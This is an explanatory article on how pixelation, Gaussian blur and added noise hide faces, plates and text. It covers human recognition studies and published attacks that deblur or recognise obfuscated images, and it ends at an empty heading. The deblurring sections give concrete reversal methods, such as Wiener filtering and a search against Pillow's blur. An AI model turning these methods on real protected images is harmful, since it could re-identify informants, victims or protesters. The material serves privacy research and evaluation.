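# Pixelation, Gaussian blur and added noise as image privacy measures, and why they carry no measurable guarantee

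## How the three filters work, and how they can fail

Pixelation, Gaussian blur and added Gaussian noise are commonly used to hide a face, number plate or text in a picture without cutting it out. Computer scientists call this obfuscation, which means altering part of an image so that its content is harder to recognise while the rest stays usable. Pixelation, also called mosaicing, turns the area into coarse squares of flat colour. Gaussian blur smears it, much as an out-of-focus lens would, and noise covers it with random grain. These filters appeal partly because a softened face disturbs a photograph less than a black box does. They also appeal because a picture seems safe to publish when an editor cannot recognise the person in it, although researchers have repeatedly built software that can.

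Newspapers use the filters to protect people who could be in danger if recognized. *Defeating Image Obfuscation with Deep Learning* (McPherson, Shokri and Shmatikov, 2016) reproduces a *Guardian* photograph of a police raid on a drug gang, with the officers' faces pixelated, and a picture of a trafficking victim in India with her face blurred. According to the article published with the raid photograph, informants and undercover officers faced possible retaliation.

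Google Street View applies blurring automatically on a very large scale. Google began testing face blurring on images of Manhattan's streets in May 2008 (The Register, *Google trials Street View face-blurring tech*, 2008). A year later, *Large-scale Privacy Protection in Google Street View* (Frome, Cheung and colleagues, 2009) described a fully automatic system that sufficiently blurred more than 89% of faces and 94–96% of number plates in samples of the imagery. Google now says the automatic blurring works in 99% of cases, and offers to blur a whole person, car or house on request.

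YouTube followed in 2012 with a button that blurs every face in a video. In *Face blurring*, the company's announcement, Conway suggested using it on protest footage, which could expose activists, and on video of a child's basketball game. *Visual Content Privacy Protection*, a 2023 survey, describes software that pixelates bystanders in live streams and blurs faces in recordings of video conferences.

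Publishers of image datasets used to train computer-vision systems have a different motive. They need pictures that are safe to release and still good enough to learn from. *Privacy Blur* (Mahloujifar, Kokhlikyan and colleagues, 2025), a study from Meta's research laboratory FAIR, calls Gaussian blur the standard method for such releases. A recent example is *BMD-45* (2026), a set of traffic-camera images with Gaussian blur over the number plates.

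In September 2026, Google Photos added a Redact pen that lets phone users apply filters like these. Google announced that month's changes in Li's *5 Google Photos updates to make the most of summer memories* (2026) and, according to Europa Press' *Google Fotos se actualiza con una herramienta que oculta información sensible* (2026), suggests using the pen to hide an address or a vehicle's plate. The user draws over the area in one of three styles. Gangwar's *These Google Photos features are now available to even more users* (2026) lists them as Mosaic, Mosaic Light and Blur. Keverenge's *First look* (2026) describes a test of the tool in an unreleased version a month earlier. Mosaic produced small blocks and Mosaic Light larger ones, so the "light" setting removed more detail. Blur produced a grain closer to static than to a smooth smear. If the released version works the same way, the app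 offers pixelation at two block sizes and something like noise, but no Gaussian blur.

### The arithmetic

A computer stores a greyscale picture as a grid of whole numbers, one per pixel, from 0 for black to 255 for white. A colour picture has three such grids, for red, green and blue, and a filter can treat each the same way. Let x be an original pixel value and y the value that replaces it.

Pixelation divides the region into squares b pixels on a side, where b is the block size, and gives every pixel in a square the square's average:

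y = (sum of the b² values of x in the block) ÷ b²

The picture keeps its dimensions, but each block now holds one number where it held b² of them. A larger b removes more.

Gaussian blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself and its neighbours. For the pixel at position i in a row,

yᵢ = Σⱼ wⱼ xᵢ₊ⱼ, with wⱼ proportional to exp(−j² ÷ 2σ²)

Here j counts steps away from the pixel, and the weights w add up to 1. The weights follow a bell curve, so close neighbours count for more than distant ones. The width of the curve in pixels, σ, sets how far the blur spreads. For a full image, the sum runs over columns as well as rows.

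Additive Gaussian noise has the shortest formula:

yᵢ = xᵢ + nᵢ

For each pixel, the software draws a new nᵢ at random from a bell curve centred on zero. The curve's standard deviation is also written σ, but it is measured in grey levels, while the σ of a blur is measured in pixels. The software sets any noisy pixel value below 0 to 0 and any above 255 to 255.

Take eight neighbouring pixels from a scanned page, where a dark stroke about two pixels wide crosses light paper.

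| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 200 | 180 | 40 | 60 | 200 | 220 | 200 | 200 |
| Pixelation, b = 4 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 120 | 205 | 205 | 205 | 205 |
| Gaussian blur, σ ≈ 0.85 pixels | 195 | 150 | 80 | 90 | 170 | 210 | 205 | 200 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 20 grey levels | 212 | 149 | 58 | 65 | 178 | 229 | 227 | 186 |

In this single-row example, a block is four adjacent pixels. The blur includes only one neighbour on each side, with weights of ¼, ½ and ¼ at this σ, and repeats the end pixel where the row runs out. Pixel 3, for instance, becomes 180/4 + 40/2 + 60/4 = 80. The noise row uses the random draws +12, −31, +18, +5, −22, +9, +27 and −14.

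Pixelation has removed the stroke. The left half of the row is still darker than the right, but the four copies of 120 could have come from dark pixels in the third and fourth positions, from dark pixels in the first and second, or from no stroke at all. Almost eleven million different runs of four grey levels average exactly 120. In the blurred row, the stroke is still visible as a shallower, wider dip. That row also still holds eight different values, each a weighted mixture of the originals, so someone who knows the weights has eight equations for eight unknowns. The stroke is clearest in the noisy row, because a σ of 20 is small beside the gap of about 150 grey levels between paper and ink. A larger σ would hide more of it.

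### Finding the region

On a real photograph the filter acts on part of the grid only, so someone or something has to choose the part. In Google Photos the user does it with a fingertip. Large collections need a machine, and Mahloujifar and colleagues describe the usual pipeline as two steps. First a detector, a program trained to find faces or plates, marks out the region. The result is a mask M, a grid as wide and as high as the picture, with a 1 at every pixel to hide and a 0 everywhere else. Then a filter F produces an altered version of the picture, and the software combines the altered and the original versions pixel by pixel:

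output = M × F(x) + (1 − M) × x

The viewer gets the filtered value where M is 1 and the original where M is 0. The same formula covers solid masking, where F(x) is one constant colour, so the hidden pixels do not affect the output.

If the detector misses a face, that face appears in full, whichever filter is used. Frome and colleagues found that the best face detectors of 2009 were not enough on their own. They set theirs to flag nearly everything that might be a face, which produced many false alarms, and added a later stage to remove those. Even so, up to one face in nine in their samples was not blurred enough. The problem is worse in video, where one clear frame can reveal a face that is blurred in a thousand others. Conway warned YouTube's users that the tool might skip some faces or frames because of the angle, lighting or video quality.

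An unaltered original may also survive. The volunteers who labelled the *BMD-45* images worked from unblurred footage, and YouTube's tool made a blurred copy and let the user decide whether to delete the original. Mahloujifar and colleagues set these problems aside and assume a good detector to study the filter alone.

### Reconstruction and recognition

A filter can fail even when it covers exactly the right pixels. A reconstruction attack, which Mahloujifar and colleagues call reversal, rebuilds all or part of the hidden picture from the obfuscated one. A recognition attack, which they call discrimination, identifies the hidden person, digit or object without rebuilding the picture. When the attack links an obfuscated image to a named person, the result is re-identification.

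An attacker can recognize what a filtered image shows even when the original pixels cannot be reconstructed. Suppose an attacker knows that the row of eight pixels comes from one of two printed characters, one with its stroke on the left and the other with the same stroke on the right. Pixelation turns the left-hand stroke into the averages 120 and 205, and the right-hand stroke into 205 and 120. An attacker who sees 120 and then 205 knows that the stroke was on the left, even though millions of rows fit those averages equally well and the eight original values cannot be recovered from them alone.

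The number of candidates, and how much they differ, matters as much as the filter's setting. Mahloujifar and colleagues observe that it is hard to make a handwritten 0 indistinguishable from a 1, because there are only two options and they look quite different, and much easier to make one face indistinguishable from a crowd of similar faces. They call reversal the stronger of the two attacks, because a good reconstruction may let the attacker tell a person from others who look somewhat alike, but later call discrimination "much stronger and less realistic". The two statements are compatible because reversal gives the attacker more information, while discrimination, as they test it, requires the attacker to already have similarly obfuscated images labeled with the right answers.

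### What an attacker may know

The filter and its settings are often easy to learn. A mosaic's blocks are visible in the published picture, and McPherson and colleagues estimated that those in the *Guardian* photograph were about 12 pixels wide. Mahloujifar and colleagues point out that some datasets come with the code that obfuscated them. An attacker may also be able to work out the mask by inspection and trial and error. Keeping the method secret helps little if anyone can use the tool. McPherson and colleagues did not know how YouTube blurred faces, so they uploaded videos of faces, applied the blur and downloaded the results.

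Attackers who want a name also need a gallery, which is a set of known people to search. The operator of a social network already has one. An attacker trying to identify a stranger in a street scene may not have a useful one. But the people with the most reason to identify someone often have a very small gallery. For example, a gang that suspects one of its dozen associates is an informant only has to search those twelve people.

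An attacker with a gallery of clear photographs can obfuscate them to make labelled examples, whose true content is known. McPherson and colleagues ran clear photographs through the filter under attack and trained a separate neural network on the output for each pairing of filter and task. They tested each network only on images not used in its training. The method requires clear photographs of the same people or the same kind of object, and Mahloujifar and colleagues caution that an attacker may not have matching examples for real-world pictures.

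In video, a head moves slightly between frames, so the edges of the blocks fall across different parts of the face, and each frame averages a different group of pixels. Several frames together can therefore contain more information about the face than any one of them. Filtered frames can differ even when the face is still. When McPherson and colleagues uploaded videos of still photographs to YouTube, its blur varied between frames that had been identical.

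Every attacker also has a prior, which is knowledge of what such images usually look like. A face has two eyes above a nose. A number plate uses a small set of characters, often in a fixed layout. A scanned page is mostly ink or paper with little in between, which rules out most of the eleven million runs that average 120. The unfiltered part of the picture may also reveal the answer by itself. Mahloujifar and colleagues describe a footballer whose face is blacked out but whose shirt still shows the team and the number. They exclude such inferences from their tests, since no treatment of the face could prevent them.

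### Accuracy, chance and guarantees

Researchers usually score a recognition attack by its top-1 accuracy, the share of cases in which the attacker's first guess is right. That figure means little without the success rate of random guessing, which is 2.5% for a gallery of 40 equally likely people, 0.19% for 530 people and 10% for the ten digits. McPherson and colleagues also report top-5 accuracy, the share of cases in which the right name is among the first five guesses, and for 40 people random guessing then succeeds 12.5% of the time. Their network named 57.75% of YouTube-blurred faces from a gallery of 40, compared with 2.5% for random guessing. This result should also be compared with the 95% that the same network design reached on the unblurred photographs, because the network makes some errors even without a filter.

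When some answers are more common than others, an attacker can ignore the picture, guess the common ones, and be right more often than one divided by the number of options. Mahloujifar and colleagues found that a plate-reading program got about 22% of characters right even after pixelation had reduced the plate to a single flat colour. They suggest that the program had learned the fixed structure of European plates. A success rate measured on one gallery also doesn't apply to another. The rate for 530 celebrities is a poor guide to a search through a city of a million people, and the same attack would probably do better for the gang with twelve suspects.

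A low score also falls short of a formal guarantee. An experiment shows what one method achieved on one dataset at one setting, so it gives only a lower bound on what the image leaks. McPherson and colleagues acknowledge that more accurate networks, or networks tailored to obfuscated images, could have scored higher than theirs. A formal guarantee is a proved upper limit on what any attacker can learn. It has to cover methods that nobody has invented yet, because a published picture will still be in circulation when someone invents them. Solid masking meets that standard for the pixels it covers, since the covered area looks the same whoever was there, and differential privacy provides such limits for randomised methods. For pixelation and blur, McPherson and colleagues found only the informal argument that people looking at the result cannot recognise the face.

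## What people and ordinary recognition software can still see

Most people who see a pixelated or blurred face just look at it, without preparing to defeat the filter. The filters have a good reputation against such viewers, even among specialists. In *Beyond Inference Intervention*, which proposes replacing real faces with generated ones, Yang, Lin and colleagues (2025) write that blurring, masking and pixelation hide identity effectively. They object mainly to the damage the filters do to the picture. Experiments with human viewers partly support the claim about identity. Viewers do badly when the face is a stranger's and the filter is coarse, and much better when they know the person.

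### Matching strangers

Bindemann, Attard and colleagues (2013), in *The effect of image pixelation on unfamiliar face matching*, asked twenty students to decide whether pairs of pictures of unfamiliar faces showed the same person. Half of the pairs did. One picture in each pair was always sharp. The other was either equally sharp or pixelated so that the face was only 20, 14 or 8 blocks wide. Researchers in this field count blocks across the face because the effect of a given block size depends on how large the face is in the picture. Blocks of 20 pixels leave eight across a face 160 pixels wide, but forty across a face 800 pixels wide.

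Accuracy fell steadily as the blocks grew, and at eight blocks it was close to the 50% expected from guessing. This is the best result for pixelation in the human studies, but the task is hard even with sharp pictures, where people typically get 10% to 30% of such pairs wrong.

*Blur vs. Block* (Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues, 2017) tested a milder filter on 53 people recruited online. Each viewer saw three group photographs, each with an arrow pointing at one target person. One photograph was unaltered, one had a blur over the target's whole body, and one had a grey rectangle over it. For each, the viewer tried to pick the target from three full-body photographs of similar-looking people, or answered "none of the above". The target was among the three choices in 79% of trials.

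| Correct answers | Unaltered | Blurred body | Grey rectangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| All trials | 81% | 68% | 19% |
| Right person among the photographs | 82% | 80% | 7% |
| Right person not among them | 79% | 44% | 70% |

Viewers of the rectangle scored 19%, about what they would have scored by answering "none of the above" every time, and most did answer that way. The blur barely hindered viewers when the right photograph was among the choices, because height and skin colour were still visible and were enough to pick out the closest of three candidates. Those features did not reveal when the right person was missing, and in those trials more than half of the viewers of a blurred picture named somebody else. That figure rests on roughly a dozen answers, but it suggests that a weak filter can also do harm by leading viewers to accuse a lookalike.

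The experiment used the lightest blur that earlier researchers had applied to faces, which made recognition easier, but the targets were strangers, which made it harder. In a companion experiment with 47 viewers, reported in *Effectiveness and Users' Experience of Face Blurring as a Privacy Protection*, Li, Vishwamitra and colleagues blurred only the face. Viewers were right 49% of the time, against 74% for clear pictures. The *Blur vs. Block* team had expected a blurred face to give less protection than a blurred body, but viewers did worse with the blurred face. Each viewer saw only one picture per condition, so the samples are too small to show which is safer.

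The companion paper cites the students' result at eight blocks as a success rate "as high as 48%", although random guessing would score 50%.

### Recognising people one knows

Pixelated faces in the news often belong to people some viewers know. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Pixelation and Blurring on Masking the Identity of Familiar Faces*, Lander, Bruce and Hill (2001) showed viewers short television clips of famous people, either moving or as stills, with the faces pixelated in one experiment and blurred in another. Viewers still recognised some of the people under both filters. With pixelation, they identified 55% of the faces at ten blocks across and 78% at twenty.

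Those two figures come from *Pixelating Familiar People in the Media* (Demanet, Dhont and colleagues, 2007), which also reports the researchers' own larger test. They showed 37 volunteers head-and-chest photographs of 90 celebrities and 90 unknown people, each for three seconds, and asked for a name or an unmistakable description. The faces were 20, 14 or 8 blocks wide, and the pixelation covered the face alone, the face and hair, or the whole figure. After the test the volunteers saw the celebrities unfiltered, and the researchers excluded any whom a volunteer did not know.

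Viewers identified 55% of the celebrities they knew, averaged over all the settings, and wrongly put a name to 8% of the unknown people. When the filter covered only the face, they recognised at least 45% even at eight blocks. The students who compared strangers at the same coarseness performed close to chance. The tasks differ, so the results are not directly comparable, but naming a celebrity from all those a viewer has ever seen is much harder than answering yes or no.

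Some of that 45% is due to hair and clothes, which would also have stayed visible with a black box over the face. Comparing the three mask sizes helps separate the causes. At eight blocks, covering the hair as well lowered recognition, and covering the chest lowered it again, so viewers had been relying on both. At twenty blocks, the size of the mask made no difference because viewers could recognize the person from the pixelated face itself. Even with the whole figure pixelated at the coarsest setting, viewers could still tell some celebrities from strangers.

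Recognising a celebrity is an imperfect stand-in for a cousin recognising an informant or an employer recognising a protester. However, *Masking the identities of celebrities and personally familiar individuals* (2017) reports that masking worked no better or worse for people the participants knew personally than for celebrities. The strongest masking stopped participants from recognising voices, but did not completely stop them from recognising faces.

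Familiarity helps viewers recognize a face in an obscured image. Someone who has seen a face hundreds of times knows what stays the same across changes in lighting and expression. Someone comparing a mosaic with a single photograph of a stranger can mistake those changes for a different person. Viewers who know the person also have fewer candidates to consider, so a few surviving cues that would fit thousands of strangers may fit only one person in their circle.

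Movement adds to this advantage. Lander and colleagues found that viewers recognised moving faces better than stills obscured by the same filter. Several frames carry more detail than one, and movement may also show a habitual nod or way of smiling. Only viewers who already know these habits can use them. This fits the wider evidence that Roark, Barrett and colleagues (2003) reviewed in *Memory for moving faces*. They concluded that facial motion helps people recognise familiar faces, but that its benefit with unfamiliar ones is less certain.

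### Why coarse structure is enough

In a photograph of a face, eyelashes, wrinkles and the edges of the lips span only a few pixels, while the outline of the head, the hairline, the shadow under the brow and the contrast between cheek and beard extend over dozens. Averaging over a small area removes the fine detail but leaves the coarse detail almost unchanged, because a broad dark patch is still dark after its pixels are averaged with their neighbours.

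In earlier experiments that Bindemann and colleagues summarise, people who had learned a set of faces recognised them best at 16 to 32 blocks across, and their performance dropped abruptly at 15. Viewers in the celebrity studies needed fewer blocks, probably because they knew the people better and could see hair and shoulders, which at least some of the earlier pictures left out.

Pixelation also adds a grid of hard, straight edges that was never in the scene, and viewers see it along with the face. Squinting, stepping back or shrinking the picture smooths away this distracting grid. That makes the coarse pattern of light and dark easier to read, though it adds no information about the person. Salvador Dalí relied on this effect in a painting that contains a blocky portrait of Abraham Lincoln, which is easier to recognise from further away. Bindemann and colleagues found that viewers matched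 pixelated faces more accurately when the images were smaller.

A pixelated image that looks safe when it fills an editor's screen may be easier to recognise as a thumbnail on a phone.

### Blurred video from home

Neustaedter, Greenberg and Boyle (2006), in *Blur Filtration Fails to Preserve Privacy for Home-Based Video Conferencing*, studied video links that stay on all day so that office workers can see whether a colleague at home is free to talk. The blur had to hide anything embarrassing while still showing whether the colleague was there.

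Twenty adults watched actors play out five scenes, from typing at a desk to undressing. Each scene began at the heaviest of ten blur levels and became clearer step by step. The filter averaged neighbouring pixels with equal weight, unlike a Gaussian blur. At level 2, each pixel was the average of an area 230 pixels wide and 153 high, about a tenth of the frame.

On average across the scenes, 15% of participants worked out who was present before level 3, and another 65% did so at levels 3 to 5. The test made this fairly easy, because participants had seen the colleague's photograph and knew that relatives might walk in, and the researchers counted correct answers even when participants were unsure. Participants typically needed two or three more levels of clarity to feel confident.

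Participants rated only levels 1 and 2 as unthreatening in every scene, so ordinary desk work was the only scene in which a single setting showed enough to be useful and hid enough to be safe. An earlier study of office scenes had also found workable settings, and the paper accepts that blur can work in mundane situations. For the undressing scene, nine of the twenty participants preferred to switch the camera off.

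The ratings measure how safe people felt. A quarter of the participants had already identified the activity at blur levels the group considered harmless. Some of those answers may have been lucky guesses, but feeling safe at a given blur level is poor evidence that nobody can see what is going on.

### Software that learned from clear pictures

Ordinary face-recognition software converts each face into a list of numbers and looks for the stored face with the closest list. It learns from clear photographs which patterns of edges and texture distinguish one person from another. A filter changes those patterns in ways that have little to do with identity, so the new list can be close to the wrong person's or to nobody's.

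In the original row of eight pixels from the scanned page, brightness jumps by 140 grey levels on each side of the dark stroke. Pixelation removes the left-hand jump and reduces the right-hand one to 85, which remains only because a block happens to end there. Blur spreads each jump over several pixels. Noise adds new jumps, including one of 63 between the first two pixels, which originally differed by 20. As a result, a program that looks for sharp edges finds too few of them or finds them in the wrong places.

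People make different errors from software. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Automated Identity Masking (AIM) Methods with Human Perception* (Orsten-Hooge, Baragchizadeh and colleagues, 2019) tested eight masking methods on videos of people driving, using human viewers and a face-recognition network. The best masks worked well against the viewers, who had little confidence in their answers. In the published version, *Evaluating Automated Face Identity-Masking Methods with Human Perception*, the network had to match masked videos to high-resolution pictures, and its pattern of successes and failures resembled the human one in some respects but not others. A ranking of masks by how well they fool people is therefore an unreliable guide to how well they fool software, and the study recommends testing both.

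Designers have been misled before when software that was not trained on obscured images failed on them. P3, a system for sharing photographs privately, splits each picture into a small encrypted part and a public part that people cannot recognise. Its designers ran standard programs for edge detection, face detection and face recognition on the public part, and when the programs failed, they concluded that the system protected privacy. McPherson and colleagues then trained a network on such public parts, at a setting the designers had recommended, and it correctly identified 97% of faces from a gallery of 40 people.

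The same retraining that worked on P3, which is not one of the three filters, also worked on pixelated and blurred faces. A low score from ordinary software may therefore mean only that nobody has trained the software on filtered pictures.

### "Nobody I showed it to could recognise it"

Demanet and colleagues note that journalists tend to judge by their own impression whether a person is unrecognisable, although they usually do not know the person. Showing a blurred portrait to others in the office is also a poor test because, like the students who compared strangers, they usually do not know the person either. Neighbours who see the newspaper do, and may still recognise them.

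Even if none of twenty colleagues recognises the face, the true recognition rate among people like them could be as high as 14%, at 95% confidence. The test puts no limit on the rate among friends, relatives or software. A publisher who uses these filters should instead show the picture to somebody who knows the subject well. If that person recognises the subject, the filter is too weak, but even if they don't, a computer might still extract identifying information from the same pixels. Mahloujifar and colleagues, for instance, found that practical versions of Gaussian blur can be reversed well enough to break privacy.

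Even the mosaics on which the students scored near chance contain more information than the students could use. One example face at the coarsest setting was 8 blocks wide and 11 high, and its 88 grey values, stored at 256 levels each, could hold up to 704 bits. Singling out one person among everyone alive takes about 33 bits. Much of what the values record is lighting, pose and expression, and neighbouring blocks partly repeat one another, so the amount useful for identifying someone is far below 704 bits. The students' scores cannot show whether it is also below 33.

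## Gaussian blur and how it is reversed

Anyone who knows the blur's weights can use the blurred version of the eight-pixel row from the scanned page to write eight equations for the eight original values. Solving them recovers the row exactly, including the dark stroke.

That works because all eight averages are whole numbers. Usually they are not, and the software rounds them before saving the file. Suppose the fourth value is off by one, 91 instead of 90. The same equations then give 199, 183, 34, 68, 194, 224, 197 and 201. The stroke is still obvious, but the error of one grey level has grown to eight in the fourth pixel, with smaller errors along the rest of the row. If every value were off by half a level in the worst possible pattern, the fourth pixel would be wrong by 16 levels.

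This blur is very light (σ of about 0.85 pixels). At the widths publishers use to hide faces, the errors grow so much that solving the equations alone produces nonsense. What an attacker can still recover depends on which parts of the picture survive the rounding.

### Blur as fading waves

Blur is a convolution, which means that the same set of weights slides across the whole picture. Convolutions are easier to understand if the picture is treated as a sum of waves, which are regular ripples of light and dark with different spacings and directions. Closely spaced ripples make up the fine detail, and widely spaced ones make up the broad shapes. A Gaussian blur makes each wave fainter but leaves it otherwise unchanged.

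*Linearity, Fourier, Aliasing and deblurring*, a chapter of an MIT textbook, illustrates blurring with a picture of two pixels. The blur replaces each pixel with 80% of itself plus 20% of its neighbour. This leaves equal pixels unchanged and shrinks the difference between unequal pixels to 60% of its size. In a full photograph, the blur likewise multiplies each wave that makes up the image by its own fixed factor, independently of the others.

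The frequency f of a wave is its number of light-dark cycles per pixel, so a wave with f = 0.1 repeats every ten pixels. Gaussian blur multiplies the strength of that wave by

exp(−2π²σ²f²)

The factor is 1 at f = 0, so the blur does not change the average brightness. The factor falls very quickly as f rises, because f is squared inside an exponential. The table shows what a blur with σ = 4 pixels does to waves that originally swing 100 grey levels above and below their average.

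| Frequency f | Pixels per cycle | Swing after blur, in grey levels | Multiplication needed to undo the blur |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 45 | 2.2 |
| 0.10 | 10 | 4.2 | 24 |
| 0.13 | 7.7 | 0.5 | 210 |
| 0.15 | 6.7 | 0.08 | 1,200 |
| 0.20 | 5 | 0.0003 | 307,000 |

The factor by which Gaussian blur multiplies each wave never reaches zero, so if files stored numbers with unlimited precision, two different pictures would always have different blurred versions, and anyone who knew σ could calculate the original. Real files have limited precision. At σ = 4, the blur shrinks the finest wave along a row (f = 0.5) by a factor of about 10³⁴, while the high-precision numbers that most scientific software uses have about 16 significant digits.

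Ordinary image files are much coarser because they round each value to the nearest of 256 levels. A ripple that swings by less than half a level mostly disappears. This happens near f = 0.13 for the waves in the table, and at roughly f = 0.52 ÷ σ for other blur widths. As a rule of thumb, blur followed by rounding removes detail that repeats more often than once every 2σ pixels and leaves the rest fainter.

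The cut-off is not perfectly sharp, because a very faint ripple still pushes a few pixels across a rounding boundary, and over many pixels those changes add up to a trace. But an attacker who could detect ripples thirty times fainter would only raise the cut-off from 0.13 to about 0.17.

A 28 × 28 pixel image has 784 pixel values. After a blur with σ = 4 and rounding, around 50 independent numbers remain above the half-level threshold. These are far too few to restore every pen mark in a handwritten digit, but they may be enough to tell a 3 from an 8.

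### Undoing the blur without drowning in noise

The most direct way to reverse the blur is to divide each wave by its factor, but this also enlarges the rounding errors in the blurred picture. These errors contain ripples of every frequency, and because rounding happens after the blur, the blur has not faded them. At f = 0.2, an error of a hundredth of a grey level becomes an error of 3,000 levels in a picture that has only 256, so the output is speckle.

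Carasso, of the US standards institute NIST, describes reversing the blur as equivalent to running the equation for heat conduction backwards in time. When heat spreads through a metal plate, small hot spots fade before broad differences do. Working out the earlier temperatures from a slightly inaccurate later measurement fails for the same reason as the division. *Deblurring Gaussian Blur* (Kimia, 1986) rearranges the equations to remove the blur exactly and stably, provided its width is known beforehand. This method prevents unnecessary errors, but it cannot bring back ripples that rounding has already erased.

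Regularised deconvolution deals with those ripples by leaving them out. It undoes the blur where the data are reliable and holds back where they are mostly error. The classic version is the Wiener filter, which *Blind deblurring*, another chapter of the MIT textbook, gives in a form equivalent to this for a Gaussian blur:

restored wave = blurred wave × K ÷ (K² + N)

K is the factor by which the blur multiplies that wave, and N is the squared strength of the noise divided by the squared strength of the picture at the same frequency. When K² is much larger than N, the formula is almost the same as dividing by K. When K² is much smaller than N, the result is close to zero.

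The waves in the table have errors of half a level against a swing of 100, so N is 0.005², or 0.000025. The filter then restores 99% of the original strength at f = 0.1, about half at 0.13 and 3% at 0.15. At 0.2 it multiplies the blurred wave by 0.13 instead of 307,000, so the wave stays missing but its error no longer ruins the rest of the picture.

MIT's *Inverse Filtering* (2026), a lecture from a signal-processing course, applied both methods to a photograph of a moving car with a number plate made illegible by motion blur. Plain division produced a useless image. Limiting the division to multiplying each wave by at most four made the plate easy to read, although ripples remained around sharp edges. A Wiener filter, with N set to 0.004 by trial and error, also worked.

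Motion blur is easier to reverse, because the blur in that photograph came close to erasing only a few waves. A Gaussian blur with σ = 4 pushes about 95% of a picture's waves below the half-level threshold.

### Searching for a picture that matches

Blur from a photo app is in some ways easier to undo than blur from a camera. Camera shake smears the corners of a frame differently from the centre, and the sensor adds noise. An app applies the same weights to the stored pixel values across the whole image, and rounding is the main source of error.

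Popular software, however, only approximates the textbook formula. *Source code for PIL.ImageFilter* documents the Gaussian blur in Pillow, the most widely used image library for Python. The filter is a sequence of equal-weight averages that approximates a bell curve, and its "radius" setting is σ. According to Mahloujifar and colleagues, the software averages three times along the rows and three times down the columns, rounds after every pass, and fills in missing pixels at the borders with a mirror image of the picture. Dividing by exp(−2π²σ²f²) therefore only approximately undoes the blur. They suggest that these details may be why earlier researchers had not tried to reverse standard blurring tools.

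Their attack replaces the division with a search. An attacker who knows exactly how the software made the published picture can test any guess at the original, by running the guess through the same steps and comparing the result with the published picture. The search looks for the guess with the smallest mismatch:

x* = the picture x that makes ‖y − G(x)‖ smallest

Here y is the published picture and G is the whole process that produced it, including the padding, the rounding and the mask. The search starts from random noise. Each step computes whether making each pixel slightly lighter or darker would bring the blurred guess closer to y, then adjusts all the pixels accordingly.

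Rounding interferes with this calculation because a tiny change to one pixel usually leaves the rounded output unchanged, so there is no indication of which direction the search should take. Mahloujifar and colleagues keep the rounding when they compare the pictures but ignore it when they calculate the direction of the next step.

For their demonstration on faces, they also repeated the search from thirty random starting points and averaged the results. Ripples too faint after blurring to affect the match keep their random starting values, which differ from run to run. Averaging cancels most of them, much as the Wiener filter suppresses ripples too faint to recover reliably.

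Hidden pixels are easier to recover near the border of the blurred region, because each blurred value there mixes them with neighbours that appear unaltered in the published picture, which leaves fewer unknowns. Some tools, including the ImageNet face-blurring software that Mahloujifar and colleagues attacked, also soften the edge of the mask so that the blur blends into its surroundings. Each published pixel along a softened edge retains some of the original, unblurred value.

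In *It's all a blur*, the blogger lcamtuf reverses a blur that replaces each pixel with the average of a 151-pixel window along its row. The difference between two neighbouring averages depends only on the pixel that left the window and the one that entered it. Starting from the border, where the padding values are known, one can therefore calculate each pixel in turn. The method recovered individual strands of hair in a detail of Botticelli's *The Birth of Venus*, with some rounding noise. When the blur ran both across and down, as a privacy blur does, this noise overwhelmed the picture unless the window was fairly small.

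### How much the search recovers

Mahloujifar and colleagues tested their attack on three kinds of images blurred with the Pillow library: handwritten digits, house-number digits from Google Street View, and number plates. They measured how well programs trained on clear images read the pictures before and after the blur was reversed. For the digits, they used a blur radius of a tenth of the image's diagonal, the setting used earlier to blur faces in ImageNet, and a larger radius of a seventh. For the plates, which carry a whole row of characters, the radii were a fiftieth and a fortieth of the diagonal.

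| Images | Blur | Correct before reversal | Correct after reversal |
|---|---|---|---|
| House-number digits | Small | 56.8% | 84.2% |
| House-number digits | Large | 29.6% | 55.4% |
| Handwritten digits | Small | 47.8% | 79.8% |
| Handwritten digits | Large | 12.9% | 58.8% |
| Number-plate characters | Small | 35% | 88% |
| Number-plate characters | Large | 26% | 60% |

On unblurred images, the programs read 94.5% of the house-number digits and 98.8% of the handwritten ones. Reversing the blur therefore restored between 40% and 73% of the accuracy lost to blurring.

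On handwritten digits under the large blur, the program did barely better than guessing before reversal and read well over half of them correctly afterwards. Fewer than 30 independent numbers per digit remain after a blur of that width, by the same count that gives 50 for σ = 4.

The program scored 22% on featureless plates, so its 26% under the large blur was almost no better, and the rise to 60% is larger than it looks. These scores are also for single characters. If a plate has seven characters and the errors are independent, 88% per character means reading the whole plate correctly about 41% of the time, and 60% means about 3%. Errors probably cluster on the worst pictures, so the real share of fully legible plates may be higher. A partial reading can also be enough to identify the car for someone who already knows its make and colour.

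A program trained on the reconstructions might score even higher. Mahloujifar and colleagues trained classifiers directly on blurred digits, and these mostly outperformed the reversal without restoring any picture. The search did not improve results on pixelated images, where every picture with the right block averages matches perfectly.

### What the attacker has to know

The tests assume that the attacker has the exact code, radius and mask, and knows how the software blended the blurred region into the rest of the image. Mahloujifar and colleagues chose these conditions to measure the blur itself in the worst case, and acknowledge that they are hard for an attacker to meet.

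The conditions are fairly realistic for datasets released with their blurring code, and for pictures blurred with a common tool at its default setting. *FDeID-Toolbox* (2026), a public software collection for anonymizing faces, documents a default Gaussian blur with a 51-pixel window and a σ calculated from the window size. Under the rule used by the OpenCV library, σ would be 8 pixels. An attacker who guesses the tool would not need to search for the setting.

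A fixed default like this also protects large faces poorly. On a face 250 pixels wide, a blur with a σ of 8 keeps about as much detail as a mosaic 32 blocks across, which is enough for people to recognise a face they have learned.

How well people can be identified from deblurred faces is still an open question. Mahloujifar and colleagues show reconstructed faces as examples, but for ethical reasons they did not measure whether anyone could recognise real people from them. They scored only digits and plates, whose characters are easier to tell apart than faces.

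By a rough frequency calculation, a blur with σ equal to a tenth of the face's diagonal leaves about 50 numbers per colour channel at any resolution, as many as a mosaic six blocks wide and eight high, though large pictures may keep perhaps twice as many because rounding errors average out over more pixels. Six blocks is coarser than any mosaic the celebrity studies tested, so a face recovered from this blur may well be unrecognisable to a stranger. It could still be enough to pick one person out of a small gallery. A narrower blur preserves far more information.

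### Unknown blur, wider blur and compression

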